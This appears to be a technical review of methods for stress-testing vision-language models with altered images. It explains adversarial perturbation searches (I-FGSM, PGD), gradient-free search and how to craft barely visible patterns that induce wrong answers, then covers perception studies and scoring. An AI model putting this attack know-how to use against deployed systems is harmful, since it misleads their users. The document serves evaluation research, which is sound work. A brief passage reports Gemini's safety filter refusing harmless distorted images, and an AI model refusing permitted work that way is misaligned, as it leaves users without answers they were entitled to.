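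The text is almost certainly correct and the two lines of the formula are swapped. Liu and colleagues stop the search early for the hallucinated cases to avoid ending up with the original image, which makes sense only if the search is moving towards that image. When discussing the number of iterations, they also write that I-FGSM increases the cosine similarity for those cases. For the correctly answered cases, a program that followed the printed formula would just return the original image, because it would start at δ = 0, where −cos already has its lowest possible value of −1.

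The update rules contain a related error. They subtract the gradient of the cosine, which lowers the cosine. This is right for correctly answered cases, although the paper calls the step "gradient ascent" when it is descent. For hallucinated cases the gradient must be added instead, but the paper doesn't give that version. These errors don't cast doubt on the experiments, but anyone who rebuilds the method from the formula alone will get the direction backwards.

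### A starting point with no slope

The start from zero causes a subtler problem. Let u be the original output f(x) and v the altered output f(x + δ), let û and v̂ be the same vectors scaled to length 1, and let c be the cosine between them. The gradient of the cosine with respect to v is

(û − c · v̂) / |v|

At δ = 0 the two images are identical, so v̂ = û and c = 1, and the gradient of c with respect to v is (û − û)/|v| = 0. The program multiplies this vector by the derivatives of the connector and the encoder to get the gradient for the pixels, which is therefore also zero. The pixel gradient is still zero if the program averages 576 separate cosines, since each has zero gradient at δ = 0.

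The cosine is at its maximum, 1, when the image is unchanged. The search tries to lower the cosine, but it starts from this maximum, where the gradient is zero.

In exact arithmetic, neither solver would ever move, because the gradient is zero and the sign of zero is also zero. On a real computer, however, rounding can leave tiny positive and negative numbers where the zeros should be. I-FGSM turns each of these into a full step of γ. The direction of that first step is more or less arbitrary, but it moves the image off the maximum, so from the second step on there is a nonzero gradient to follow.

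The raw-gradient solver multiplies the same tiny numbers by γ, so it barely moves. In the two-pixel example, the slope near the top is proportional to the distance already covered, so each step with γ = 0.5/255 increases that distance by about 0.2%, and 500 steps increase it less than threefold. If rounding had moved the pixels by a thousandth of a level on the file's scale, they would end up less than three thousandths of a level from where they began.

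VHExpansion's PGD did cause many new wrong answers, so the program that Liu and colleagues ran must have moved off the flat starting point somehow. A much larger step size, a little noise at the start, or some randomness in the model's own computation could explain this. The flat start is a property of the published formula, and their software may well avoid it. I-FGSM usually lowered accuracy more than PGD, but some of that difference may come from the starting point and the step size rather than from any general advantage of using the gradient's sign.

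*FaceQAN* (2022), a method for judging the quality of face photographs, also runs an attack that compares an image's embedding with itself. It adds a very small amount of random noise to the image before the first step to make the gradient non-zero. Because the noise sends the search in an arbitrary direction, *FaceQAN* repeats the procedure with several independently drawn noise patterns. The random start that Mądry and colleagues use would also work.

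### The question is not in the formula

The objective doesn't include the question or the correct answer. They matter only at the start, when they determine whether the model was right and therefore whether the program lowers the cosine or keeps it high. The search doesn't depend on whether the question is about the spots on a wing or the colour of the sky behind it.

This does little harm in MMVP, where every image has one question. But VHTest's 1,200 cases share 650 images, and POPE has 18 cases for each photograph. Suppose a model answers 15 of a photograph's 18 questions correctly. The objective and the starting point are the same for all 15, so the program computes the same pattern 15 times, apart from numerical noise. The three wrong answers lead to three more images, which differ only in their random starts. The 18 new test cases therefore use one strongly perturbed image and three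 slightly grainy ones.

A tester can save most of the computation by finding the pattern once per photograph and reusing it for each question. But if the pattern wipes out most of the scene, a whole batch of answers can go wrong together, and counting them as 15 independent failures overstates how much the tester has learned. The photograph is therefore a better statistical unit than the question. For a similar reason, *VLTEST* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026), a study of automated testing for vision-language models, computes its margins of error by resampling the source images.

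Sorting by the first answer can also separate a question from its negation. LLaVA-1.5 tends to answer "yes" to everything, so for a photograph with a dog, it would answer correctly when asked whether there is a dog and incorrectly when asked the negated question. If the program treats the two questions as separate cases, it makes one image to change the right answer and another to preserve the wrong one. VHExpansion's main score gives credit only when a model answers both questions correctly, so it would combine answers about two different images. Using the same altered copy for every question about a photograph would avoid this.

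Because the attack leaves out the question, it also doesn't target a particular error. Lowering the cosine moves the embeddings away from the original in whatever direction is easiest. If the image contains a dog, losing the dog's trace from the embeddings may be enough to produce a false "no" to the question about it. If there is no dog, the error would be a false "yes", and moving the embeddings away from the original doesn't necessarily move them towards those of a picture of a dog. Other methods do target a chosen error. *GHOST*, for example, optimises an image's embedding to make the model report an absent object.

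### Searching without gradients

Outside testers cannot compute gradients for closed models because the developers do not release the parameters. They can still alter an image, look at the model's answer and use it to choose the next alteration. The simplest version, used by Jung and colleagues, is to redraw camera and software settings at random. Random redrawing works because an everyday change has only a few settings, whereas a freely chosen pixel pattern has hundreds of thousands of values.

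Yousaf, Arrieta and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Based Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software*, describe a more systematic search called MetaVLM. They wanted to test models for underwater robots that collect rubbish, and they chose six changes with narrow ranges:

- rotation by up to 5° either way;
- zoom by a factor of 0.7 to 1.3;
- histogram equalisation, which strengthens contrast, with a limit of 1 to 2;
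- downsampling to between 0.9 and 1 of the original size;
- horizontal shear of up to 0.15;
- a sideways shift of up to 3%.

A candidate consists of twelve numbers: an on/off switch and a setting for each change. The program applies the switched-on changes in a fixed order.

MetaVLM scores each candidate on the size of the alteration and its effect on the model. To calculate the size, it divides each active change's distance from "no change" by the maximum possible distance, then adds the results. A rotation of 3° out of a possible 5° and a shift of 2% out of a possible 3% give 3/5 + 2/3, or about 1.27. The effect is the difference between the model's outputs before and after the alteration. For BLIP, which lists objects with counts, a difference of x in the count for one class adds x/(x + 1). If one fish becomes three and the only plant disappears, the effect is 2/3 + 1/2, or about 1.17.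 For CLIP, which gives confidence scores instead, the effect is the sum of the changes in confidence.

The aim is a small alteration with a large effect. These goals conflict, so generally no single alteration is best. Yousaf and colleagues use NSGA-II, a widely used genetic algorithm for such trade-offs. It keeps a population of candidate alterations and ranks them by whether any other candidate beats them on one goal without doing worse on the other. It then combines and randomly mutates the better candidates to make the next generation. Over many generations, the population approaches a curve of best trade-offs, from barely visible changes with a small effect to larger changes with a large effect.

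Yousaf and colleagues compared MetaVLM with purely random search on 30 underwater photographs that BLIP had classified correctly. MetaVLM did better overall, but random search found better trade-offs for BLIP on several photographs. With only twelve numbers to choose, random draws cover much of the space, which limits the advantage of a more sophisticated search. BLIP and CLIP are also old models, and CLIP by itself only scores how well a text matches an image.

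Another problem is that MetaVLM searches for changes in the output, whether or not the new output is wrong. If zooming in by a factor of 1.3 pushes a bottle out of the frame, a model that stops reporting the bottle is correct, but the search still rewards the candidate for its large effect. This problem affects a search more than a fixed list of image changes, because a search selects whatever alters the output most.

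VLTest, the method of Duan and colleagues, includes a check for such cases. It needs no gradients either, but it does not use everyday changes, and it applies its alterations in a fixed order regardless of the model's answers. A separate network, a VQGAN, converts the image into a 32 by 32 grid of codes from a vocabulary of 8,192, each representing a kind of visual content. VLTest takes the 15 codes that occur most often in the image, replaces every occurrence of each with another code, and turns the grid back into an image. The less similar the replacement codes are to the originals, the stronger the change.

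Converting an image to codes and back can itself alter small details, such as colours or the number of objects. Duan and colleagues therefore compare each variant with a rebuilt copy of the original, and they test a model only on images for which it still answers correctly when shown the rebuilt copy. They discard variants whose embeddings differ too much from the original's. When a model's answer to a remaining variant differs from the reference answer, another vision-language model judges whether the original answer still holds for the altered input, without seeing the tested model's answer. It then assesses whether the tested model's answer is wrong.

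As a baseline, Duan and colleagues also tried a genetic algorithm that altered the same kind of codes and used the model's score for the correct answer to guide the search towards failures. Each method could query the model 1,000 times per image. VLTest's fixed sequences of image and text variants found 1.8 to 2.5 times as many confirmed failures as this search and a comparable one for text, even though both baselines had access to scores that VLTest does not use.

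## How different are the new images, and does the old answer still hold?

An altered image can differ from its original in four ways: in its pixel values, in how it looks to a person, in the numbers a model computes from it, and in what it shows. A large change in one can come with little or no change in another. Shifting a picture of a pebble beach sideways by four pixels changes nearly every pixel value, but the picture looks the same. A blur that removes a distant bird from a clear sky changes very few pixel values, but the correct answer to "Is there a bird in the image?" changes from yes to no.

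### Distance in pixels

The simplest measure is the largest change to any single value, ‖δ‖∞, which is what the budget ε limits. The root-mean-square (RMS) change takes all n values into account:

RMS = √((1/n) · Σ δᵢ²)

Papers on image quality usually convert this into a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels:

PSNR = 20 · log₁₀(1/RMS)

The 1 is the full range of a pixel value. A higher PSNR means a closer match, and halving the RMS change adds about 6 dB.

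VHExpansion's noise has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.08, so its RMS change is also 0.08 and its PSNR is 20 · log₁₀(12.5), or 21.9 dB. Clipping removes some of the noise, which raises the PSNR slightly. An adversarial pattern within 8/255 has a PSNR of at least 30.1 dB, with the minimum occurring when every value changes by the full 8/255.

| Change | Largest change (0–255 scale) | RMS change (0–255 scale) | PSNR |
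|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern within 4/255 | 4 | at most 4 | at least 36.1 dB |
| Pattern within 8/255 | 8 | at most 8 | at least 30.1 dB |
| Pattern within 16/255 | 16 | at most 16 | at least 24.0 dB |
| Noise of 0.08, before clipping | about 95 | 20.4 | 21.9 dB |
| Brightening by 0.5, all shades of grey equally common | 127.5 | 104 | 7.8 dB |

The everyday change is therefore much larger. The noise's RMS change is at least two and a half times that of a pattern within 8/255, and its largest change to any value in a 336 by 336 pixel image is typically about twelve times the pattern's. Even a pattern that uses the full 16/255 budget is smaller than the noise.

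The PSNR after brightening, blur or JPEG compression depends on the picture. Liu and colleagues give the settings for these changes but not the resulting distances. Simple pictures show how wide the range is. The last row of the table is for a grey picture in which every shade is equally common. Blur with a radius of 5 pixels leaves a flat sky unchanged. It gives a PSNR of about 27 dB for a picture 336 pixels wide that is half black and half white, and about 6 dB for a checkerboard of single pixels, which turns almost uniformly grey. JPEG at quality 30, in the most widely used software, shifts the brightness of a flat patch by less than 2 on the 0–255 scale. But it can completely remove the finest of its 64 wave patterns, even when that pattern has an RMS strength of 10.

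PSNR also doesn't depend on how a change is spread across the image. Adding 0.08 to every pixel value gives the same 21.9 dB as the noise, but the result is a clean, slightly lighter picture.

### Distance in appearance

Several other measures try to follow what people see. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the two images one small window at a time. With μ for the mean of a window, σ² for its variance and σ_xy for the covariance between the two versions, it is

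SSIM = [(2μ_x μ_y + C₁) / (μ_x² + μ_y² + C₁)] · [(2σ_xy + C₂) / (σ_x² + σ_y² + C₂)]

The first factor compares brightness, and the second compares contrast and pattern. The constants C₁ and C₂, usually 0.0001 and 0.0009 for pixel values between 0 and 1, prevent division by zero. Identical windows score 1, and the image's score is the average over all windows.

VHExpansion's noise has a variance of 0.0064. In a perfectly flat window, this makes the second factor 0.0009/(0.0064 + 0.0009), or about 0.12. In a textured window with a standard deviation of 0.2, the factor is about 0.93. People also find grain easier to see in a clear sky than in foliage.

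LPIPS measures how different two images look by running both through a trained image network and comparing the network's activations. The comparison uses weights fitted to people's judgements of which pictures look alike. Identical images score 0, and higher scores mean greater differences.

Colour difference, ΔE, uses a colour space called CIELAB, in which equal distances are meant to look about equally large. It has one axis for lightness, L, and two for colour, a and b, and in its simplest form

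ΔE = √(ΔL² + Δa² + Δb²)

Jung and colleagues average the colour difference, ΔE, over all pixels and print the result beside their example images. As a rule of thumb, people begin to notice a ΔE of about 2 when two colours are side by side. The upward exposure shifts that Jung and colleagues call subtle raise a middle grey by at least 8 on the 0–255 scale, which gives a ΔE of at least about 3. Anyone comparing the two versions would probably notice that, though few people would think the altered one damaged. VHExpansion's brightening turns black into middle grey, a ΔE of about 53.

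*RAID* (2025) is a collection of images altered with adversarial patterns to mislead detectors of AI-generated pictures. At budgets of 8, 16 and 32/255, the average SSIM is 0.85, 0.63 and 0.47, and the average LPIPS is 0.09, 0.24 and 0.40. *RAID* avoids calling even the faintest of these patterns imperceptible, because a low measured distance does not establish that people cannot see a change.

### When people notice an adversarial pattern

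Liu and colleagues call their 8/255 patterns imperceptible or nearly so, but report no test with viewers. Researchers who asked viewers about other patterns of the same strength got very different answers.

| What people did | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said whether a single bird photograph was altered | over half detected | over 80% detected | not tested |
| Picked the altered one of two face photographs | 35% correct | 60.8% correct | 88.3% correct |
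| Said whether a single image was altered to mislead a vision-language model | not tested | 27.4% detected | 42% detected |

The bird photographs come from Redgrave and Czajka's *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025). They recruited 330 people online, showed them examples of altered and unaltered pictures, and then gave each person 50 images one at a time. The viewers caught most patterns at 4/255, even without an original to compare with, but usually missed the faintest ones, at 1/255.

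*An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) tests a method that adds patterns to portraits to stop image generators from learning to imitate the person. Twenty-six volunteers saw each portrait next to its altered copy and chose "first", "second" or "both images are the same". The paper treats the 35% at 4/255 as chance because there were three options. But "the same" was never correct, so viewers who saw no difference and said so would have scored zero. The 35% may therefore include many people who did see something. However, the paper reports a PSNR of about 60 dB for its images, while the minimum at that budget is 36.1 dB. If that figure is right, the RMS change was only about a quarter of one step on the 0–255 scale, a small fraction of what the budget allowed.

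The low detection rates in the last row are from *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), which presents an attack called M-Attack-V2. A second experiment in the same paper compared four attacks at a budget of 16/255. Participants saw 40 images, were told that exactly half were altered, and picked the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the images from one older attack, 54% from another, and about 30% from each of the two versions of M-Attack. All 40 images were altered, so the percentages show the attacks' relative visibility, not detection rates. Still, patterns with the same budget can differ greatly in visibility.

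In an older experiment, from *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019), 36 people compared originals with altered copies and scored each pair 1 (no visible difference), 2 (visible but not annoying) or 3 (annoying). The average was below 2 for budgets up to 8/255 and above 2.5 for 16/255 and 32/255. With an average just under 2, most people could still have seen a difference.

A perturbation within a budget of 8/255 can therefore still be visible. This matters for the claim that an attack could go unnoticed, but much less for a hallucination test, where a visible pattern is harmless as long as the picture still shows what the question is about.

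### Can people and models tell what has happened to an image?

A viewer who knows that an image is badly blurred can take the blur into account. *DistortBench* (Goyal, Eppa and Bannihatti Kumar, 2026) tested how well people and models judge such damage without seeing the original. It applied 27 kinds of distortion at five severities to 100 photographs, giving 13,500 images. Each question asked for the kind and severity together and offered four options.

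Most of the severity levels come from an existing collection in which viewers rated picture quality. The average rating fell steadily from 4.08 at level 1 to 2.01 at level 5. The levels therefore measure how good an image looks to viewers, and are better grounded than a tester's guess at what counts as "mild".

The best of 18 models, Qwen3.5 27B, chose correctly 61.9% of the time. GPT-5.4, the only closed model in the comparison, scored 51.6%. Three people with experience in imaging answered 256 of the questions and averaged 60.2% individually. Their majority vote was right 65.7% of the time, but that figure excludes 23 images on which no two of them agreed. Counting those as failures lowers it to about 60%, so there is little sign of a human advantage overall.

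People and models did differ on particular distortions. The people correctly identified the traces of noise-removal software 83.3% of the time, while the models averaged 26.2%. Individually, people got the type of distortion right 83.6% of the time and its severity 69.9% of the time. Every model underestimated the damage more often than it overestimated it, and a model that underestimates the damage has less basis for treating its reading of the image as uncertain.

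The scores are reason for some caution because the pattern of the answer options can reveal the correct one. One wrong option has the right type but the wrong level, another has the right level but the wrong type, and the third has both wrong. In the paper's example, "Gaussian blur" and "Level 3" each appear twice, and only the correct answer combines them. Someone who spotted this pattern could usually answer without looking at the image, though scores around 60% suggest that few people or models relied on it. Each question also states that the image is distorted, so even a perfect score would not show that anyone would have noticed the distortion unprompted.

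### Distance inside the model

The usual measure of distance between two embeddings is cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity. A cosine distance is hard to interpret alone because the embeddings of quite different pictures may be close together. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares the distance between an image and its altered copy with the typical distance between unrelated images.

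They used Qwen3-VL-2B, a small open model, and questions from SEED-Bench, a general multiple-choice test. They took the numbers from the language model's last layer, at five points before and during the answer. The percentages below use the average over the words of a freely written answer. For that average, the mean distance between unrelated images was 0.228. The last column uses the final piece of the prompt, just before the model answers an open question.

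| Change | Share of the distance between unrelated images | Cosine distance just before the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways or vertical shift | 4.1% | 0.011 |
| Padding or cropping | 4.6% | 0.012 |
| Scaling | 4.8% | 0.016 |
| Scaling and padding | 5.7% | 0.019 |
| Rotation | 8.8% | 0.037 |
| Text overlay | 77.7% | 0.134 |

Geometric changes thus leave the model's internal state close to where it was on average, but their effects vary widely. For shifts, the mean distance is 4.1 points and the standard deviation is 14.8. Since a distance cannot be negative, most shifts must have had almost no effect while a few moved the state a long way.

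Part of the 77.7% for text overlays comes from the model changing its answer, rather than from the writing making the picture resemble a different one. The overlaid text is an instruction to choose a particular option, and if the model then writes a different answer, the average over the answer's words changes too. Wani and colleagues acknowledge this and base their conclusions about drift mainly on the points before the answer. The effect there is still large, with the overlay moving the state about 3.6 times as far as a rotation does, compared with a ratio of almost nine in the percentages.

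These distances come from a much later stage than the connector, where VHExpansion's adversarial search operates, so we can infer little from them about how far its patterns push an image. Distance also doesn't reliably predict whether the answer will change. In one comparison by Jung and colleagues, changes that altered the answer moved the model's internal state no further on average than changes that did not (15.2 against 15.6).

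### How varied are the new images?

Altered copies of a photograph all show the same scene. Applying four everyday changes separately to each of 500 POPE photographs produces 2,000 new images, but no new kitchens or streets and no objects in unusual places. If a model fails on a kind of scene missing from the original 500, this test won't detect that failure, however many copies the tester makes.

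A standard formula from survey statistics estimates how little the copies add. Testing m versions of a photograph gives as much information as testing m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent photographs, where ρ is the correlation between the results for two versions of the same photograph. With five versions and an illustrative correlation of 0.8, that is 5/4.2, or about 1.2. The 500 photographs and their 2,000 copies would then give about as much information about a model's average performance as 595 independent photographs.

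VHTest's generated scenes differ in their objects, settings and layout more than altered copies of a COCO photograph could. For each kind of error, Huang and colleagues gave the image generator a single description, merged from ten, and the generator added its own details to each request. The variety is still limited, because all the cases for a given kind of error come from one description and all the pictures come from one generator. The choice of generator also affects accuracy. When Huang and colleagues tried four generators on counting questions, with 30 cases each, the three models they tested had their lowest average accuracy, 0.144, on the pictures from DALL·E 3.

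A photograph and its blurred copy differ only in the blur, so a tester can attribute a new wrong answer to the blur, apart from any randomness in the model's output. A newly generated scene has no original to compare it with, so when a model fails on it, the cause could be the objects, the layout or the drawing style. But a tester who wants to know how often a model hallucinates in general needs new scenes more than new altered copies.

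### Where the old answer fails

Difference in meaning is the hardest of the four to measure, because it depends on the question. The direct way is to show people only the altered image, ask them the question, and count how often they give the old answer. Liu and colleagues instead assume that the answer "should remain unchanged" when the change is slight. For several of the changes described earlier, it is easy to find questions whose answers do change.

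Colour questions show most clearly how altering an image can make the stored answer wrong. For example, the stored answer to whether a coat is light grey is "yes", but VHExpansion's brightening makes the coat white. A model that answers "no" is then correct about the new image, but the test counts its answer as a hallucination. Brown objects that turn orange cause the same problem. A tester would need to check each of VHTest's colour questions before brightening its image.

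Blur can hide small details, so a blurred image may no longer contain the answer to a question about the writing on a sign or a computer mouse at the far end of a room.

A horizontal flip reverses answers about left and right and mirrors any writing. Milder geometric changes can also make the old answer wrong by altering the edges of the picture. Cropping 16 pixels from each side may remove the only visible part of a chair. The wrap-around shifts that Rosenfeld and colleagues used may split a person at the border into two slivers on opposite sides. The answer to how many people there are, or who is on the left, then depends on how one interprets the edit.

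For questions about whether an object is present, damage of this kind can invalidate the old answer "yes" but usually leaves "no" as the best answer. Blur can remove the visible evidence for a dog, but it rarely creates evidence for one. In a set like POPE, where half the answers are "yes", most invalid cases will therefore be "yes" questions, which will make models look more prone to overlooking objects than they are.

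Adversarial patterns are less likely to make the old answer wrong. With a budget of 8/255, the pattern can change each side of an edge by at most 8 on the 0–255 scale, so it can reduce the difference between them by at most 16. Any edge with a larger difference remains. The pattern might hide a black cat on a black sofa, but it cannot hide a red bus on a grey street. VHExpansion's noise doesn't guarantee that strong edges remain, although it rarely hides anything large.

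### Did anyone check?

Liu and colleagues had four annotators check 100 pairs of original and negated questions from each of the three test sets, and the annotators agreed that every negation was correct. With no errors in 100 pairs, the true error rate in a set is probably below about 3%. But the annotators judged only the wording of the questions. The paper reports no check that the altered images still support the stored answers, even though a misleading image would corrupt a test case just as a bad negation would.

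Wani and colleagues treat their changes as preserving the meaning of the image, which is reasonable for a small shift but less so for a crop. Jung and colleagues keep their changes mild and compare each answer with the model's own answer to the original image, whether or not that answer was right. This avoids relying on the stored answer, but a change in the model's answer could still be justified if the altered image had lost the relevant detail. VLTest uses a second vision-language model for its check, which takes little effort, but that model may make the same mistakes.

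Having people check the altered images would take little work. For each combination of change and question type, a few people could answer a sample of the questions, seeing only the altered image and allowed to answer "cannot tell". Two hundred cases per combination without a failure would put the error rate below about 1.5%. Testers could drop any combination that did badly, such as colour questions after brightening.

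### Missing evidence or a misreading?

When a model gives a wrong answer to a blurred picture, either the picture no longer shows the answer or it does and the model misread it. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know*, developed a series of tests that separates several such causes. They worked with questions that need both sight and knowledge, such as which region an insect in a photograph is native to. First they replaced each image with a blank white one and discarded any question that one of their four models could still answer. The others went through these steps:

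1. They asked the model whether the picture showed the named insect, and then asked about three wrong names. Only a "yes" to the right name and a "no" to all three others counted as recognition. A model answering at random would pass one time in sixteen.
2. If the model recognised the insect, they made the image gradually worse with blur, noise, JPEG compression and downsampling, and asked again after each stage. They kept the first version in which the model no longer recognised it and labelled that a visual-evidence failure. An insect that the model failed to recognise even in the clear picture was an unknown entity.
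3. If the model recognised the insect but answered the original question wrongly, they asked again with the insect's name in the question. A right answer now meant that the model knew the fact but had failed to retrieve it from the picture. A wrong one meant that it probably did not know the fact.

The distinction is useful because each kind of failure needs a different remedy. A clearer image helps with the first kind but not with a missing fact. In a trial, Vo and colleagues predicted the kind of failure from the model's internal state before it answered, then applied the matching remedy. This raised the accuracy of the final answers by 31 to 39 percentage points.

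The second step finds the point at which a particular model stops recognising something, which may come well before the point at which a person would. An image between those points still contains the evidence, and the model has misread it. Vo and colleagues describe their labels as operational and specific to each model, not as proof of the cause. To separate lost evidence from a misreading, someone testing for hallucination needs a reference outside the model, and the obvious one is people looking at the same damaged image. If people can still count six spots on the butterfly's wings and the model answers four, the model has misread the image. If people cannot count the spots either, the image supports neither answer.

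### When "I cannot tell" is the right answer

In that last case, the best answer is that the image does not show how many spots there are. A yes/no test doesn't allow that answer, so the model must choose yes or no. If its choice matches the stored answer, it gets credit for something it could not have seen.

Borszukovszki and colleagues asked three models from 2023 and 2024 (GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus) open-ended questions about images with noise, blur or JPEG compression, at five levels of severity. The models had to give a confidence level with each answer. The researchers considered it desirable for a model to decline to answer when the image was too distorted, and marked such responses neither right nor wrong. Because a person had to read each of the more than 3,700 answers, they used only 36 easy questions, 29 hard ones and 13 about counting.

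They used the expected calibration error to measure how closely stated confidence matched accuracy. To compute it, they grouped the answers by stated confidence, took the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps, weighted by group size. If a model claims 90% confidence for ten answers and gets six right, the gap is 30 percentage points.

All three models were overconfident on the easy questions, and more so as the damage to the images became more severe. This increase was clearer on the hard questions, for all three kinds of damage. Accuracy fell much more than confidence as the images got worse. When asked what was on a sheep, GPT-4V identified the ear tag in the clean picture with 95% confidence. With moderate noise added, it reported nothing unusual, again with 95% confidence. Claude 3 Opus lowered its confidence as a photograph of a bridge in Kyoto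 became more blurred, but it never went below 60% and later placed the scene at Lake Como in Italy.

The models refused more often at higher severities, though not evenly. Under blur, GPT-4V declined far more of the easy questions than the other two models and also had the lowest calibration error. Under noise, the three models refused about equally often but still differed in calibration, so refusal rates don't fully explain the calibration differences. In eight cases, Gemini declined because its safety filter flagged the image, although none of the images was explicit. Borszukovszki and colleagues suspect that the filter mistook heavy distortion for explicit content. A tester who gives credit for refusals has to separate these cases from those where the model declined because it couldn't tell the answer from the image.

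A model also should not get credit for declining whenever an image looks poor, since it could then avoid every error by refusing to answer questions about damaged images. Whether "I cannot tell" is right depends on the question as much as on the damage. Blur may hide the spots on a butterfly's wings while leaving the butterfly easy to see, and a model that then declines to say whether there is a butterfly has also failed.

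## How should answers to altered images be scored?

Accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly, is a misleading score for a yes/no test when the model tends to answer "yes" regardless of the image. Liu and colleagues report this tendency in LLaVA-1.5. A model that always answers "yes" scores 90% on a test where "yes" is correct for 90% of the questions and 10% on a test where it is correct for 10%, although it ignores the image in both.

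Balancing the set, as POPE does, reduces the problem, but *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) points out that the same model still scores 50% without using the image. Accuracy on a balanced set also hides differences between models. Suppose one model reports 95% of the objects that are in the pictures and 40% of those that are not, while another reports 77.5% and 22.5%. Both have an accuracy of 77.5%, but the first reports absent objects almost twice as often.

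Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study human observers, separates how well a model tells "yes" cases from "no" cases and which answer it leans towards. With H for the share of present objects that the model reports, F for the share of absent objects that it reports, and z for the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution,

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A d′ of 0 means that the model's answers do not distinguish present from absent objects, and a negative c means that they are biased towards "yes". The first model above has a d′ of 1.90 and a c of −0.70, and the second has a d′ of 1.51 and a c of 0. The first model distinguishes present from absent objects better, but loses that advantage because it answers "yes" too often.

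Among recent models too, the one with the highest d′ is not always the most accurate. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) asked 19 models whether portraits were real or AI-generated. Claude Fable 5 had the highest d′, 3.41, and identified every AI-generated portrait, but it also labeled 22.7% of the real photographs as AI-generated. Its accuracy, with real and generated portraits weighted equally, was 88.6%. GPT-5.6 Sol had a lower d′ of 3.13 but a milder bias, and its accuracy was 92.8%.

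The formulas don't work when H or F is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. Kim and colleagues avoid this by adding a small correction to the counts. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026) uses a cruder check that always works, comparing the share of "yes" among a model's answers with the share among the correct answers.

### Negation and symmetric accuracy

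VHExpansion asks every question twice, once as written and once negated. GPT-4o writes the negated version, and its prompt allows only two methods. It can reword the question as a statement and put "Is it false" in front, or, in simple cases, change "a" or "an" to "no". Symmetric accuracy is the share of these pairs in which the tested model answers both questions correctly.

Liu and colleagues compare the two scores for a model that guesses. Let q be the share of questions whose correct answer is "yes", and let p be the probability that the guesser says "yes", whatever the image or the question. The guesser is right if the answer is "yes" and it says "yes", or if the answer is "no" and it says "no":

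accuracy = qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)

This equals 1 − p + (2p − 1)q, so it depends on q unless p is exactly ½.

For symmetric accuracy, take first a question whose answer is "yes". The guesser must say "yes" to it and "no" to the negation, which has probability p(1 − p) if the two guesses are independent. If the answer is "no", it must say "no" and then "yes", with probability (1 − p)p, which is the same. Therefore

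symmetric accuracy = q · p(1 − p) + (1 − q) · p(1 − p) = p(1 − p)

For a guesser that says "yes" 90% of the time, the two scores are:

| Share of "yes" answers in the set (q) | Accuracy | Symmetric accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.09 |

Liu and colleagues call symmetric accuracy "unbiased," meaning that it does not depend on q, but it still depends on p. Among guessers that ignore the image, one that tosses a fair coin gets 0.25, the highest value that p(1 − p) can take, while one that says "yes" 99% of the time gets 0.01 and one that always says "yes" gets 0. A symmetric accuracy near zero may therefore mean only that the model gives the same answer to every question, and a fall from 0.25 to 0.05 does not necessarily mean that the model has become worse at recognizing what is in the image.

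This probably explains an odd result in the paper. When Liu and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5 on adversarially altered MMVP images, symmetric accuracy rose from 0.037 at temperature 0 to 0.104 at 0.8. Temperature controls how random a model's answers are, and they suggest that the model explores more diverse outputs when it is higher. A simpler explanation follows from the formula. If a model gives the same answer to both questions, adding some randomness will make it get both right by luck more often, even if it sees the images no better.

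The proof also assumes that the two guesses are independent. A model that doesn't use the image but handles negation correctly would break this assumption, because it would always give opposite answers to the two questions. It would then get both right or both wrong, so its symmetric accuracy would equal its ordinary accuracy and depend on q again. Such a model is plausible, since one that Wani and colleagues tested on POPE's questions with a blank image answered "no" to nearly all of them. If it also answered "yes" to all the negated questions, its symmetric accuracy on POPE would be about 0.5, twice the supposed ceiling for guessing.

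A bigger concern in practice is that negated questions are hard to answer for reasons unrelated to vision. If a photograph has no dog in it, the correct answer to "Is there no dog in the image?" is "yes", but many people would say "No, there isn't". On POPE's unaltered photographs, GPT-4o got about 14% of the original questions wrong and 50% of the negated ones. The photographs were the same for both, so a failure to see the objects is unlikely to explain the difference. The annotators who approved the negated questions checked their logic, not how people would answer them.

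Testers can get the benefit of pairing without negated questions such as "Is there no dog?". POPE already has questions about present and absent objects for every photograph, so a tester could give credit only when the model answers one of each correctly. MMVP's scoring applies the same principle to pairs of images. A model that guessed each answer independently would again score p(1 − p).

The choice of score can change which model looks better. On POPE, Cambrian-1 scores higher than LLaVA-NeXT on accuracy (0.887 against 0.879) but lower on symmetric accuracy (0.745 against 0.798).

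### What "new successful" cases count

Liu and colleagues also report how many "new successful" test cases each change produces, where a case is successful if the model gets it wrong. For LLaVA-1.5 on MMVP, JPEG compression produces 253 and the adversarial method I-FGSM produces 416. Despite the word "new", the model probably hallucinated in most of these cases before the images were changed.

On the unaltered images, LLaVA-1.5 answered about 254 of 600 questions wrong. The paper doesn't report this total, but it can be calculated from other figures. The model's accuracy on MMVP's 300 original questions is 0.638, which means about 109 wrong answers, and the paper lists another 145 failures on the negated questions. The counts for altered images must also cover both versions of each question, since 416 is more than the 300 original questions.

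The same calculation works for the other two test sets. The clean totals in the table are inferred, and the figures below them are from Liu and colleagues.

| LLaVA-1.5, wrong answers | MMVP (of 600) | VHTest (of 2,400) | POPE (of 18,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images, original questions | 109 | 550 | 1,251 |
| Clean images, negated questions | 145 | 599 | 3,978 |
| **Clean images, total** | **254** | **1,149** | **5,229** |
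| JPEG compression | 253 | 1,168 | 5,260 |
| Defocus blur | 256 | 1,162 | 5,429 |
| Brightness | 270 | 1,160 | 5,502 |
| Gaussian noise | 275 | 1,142 | 5,297 |
| I-FGSM | 416 | 1,493 | 7,588 |

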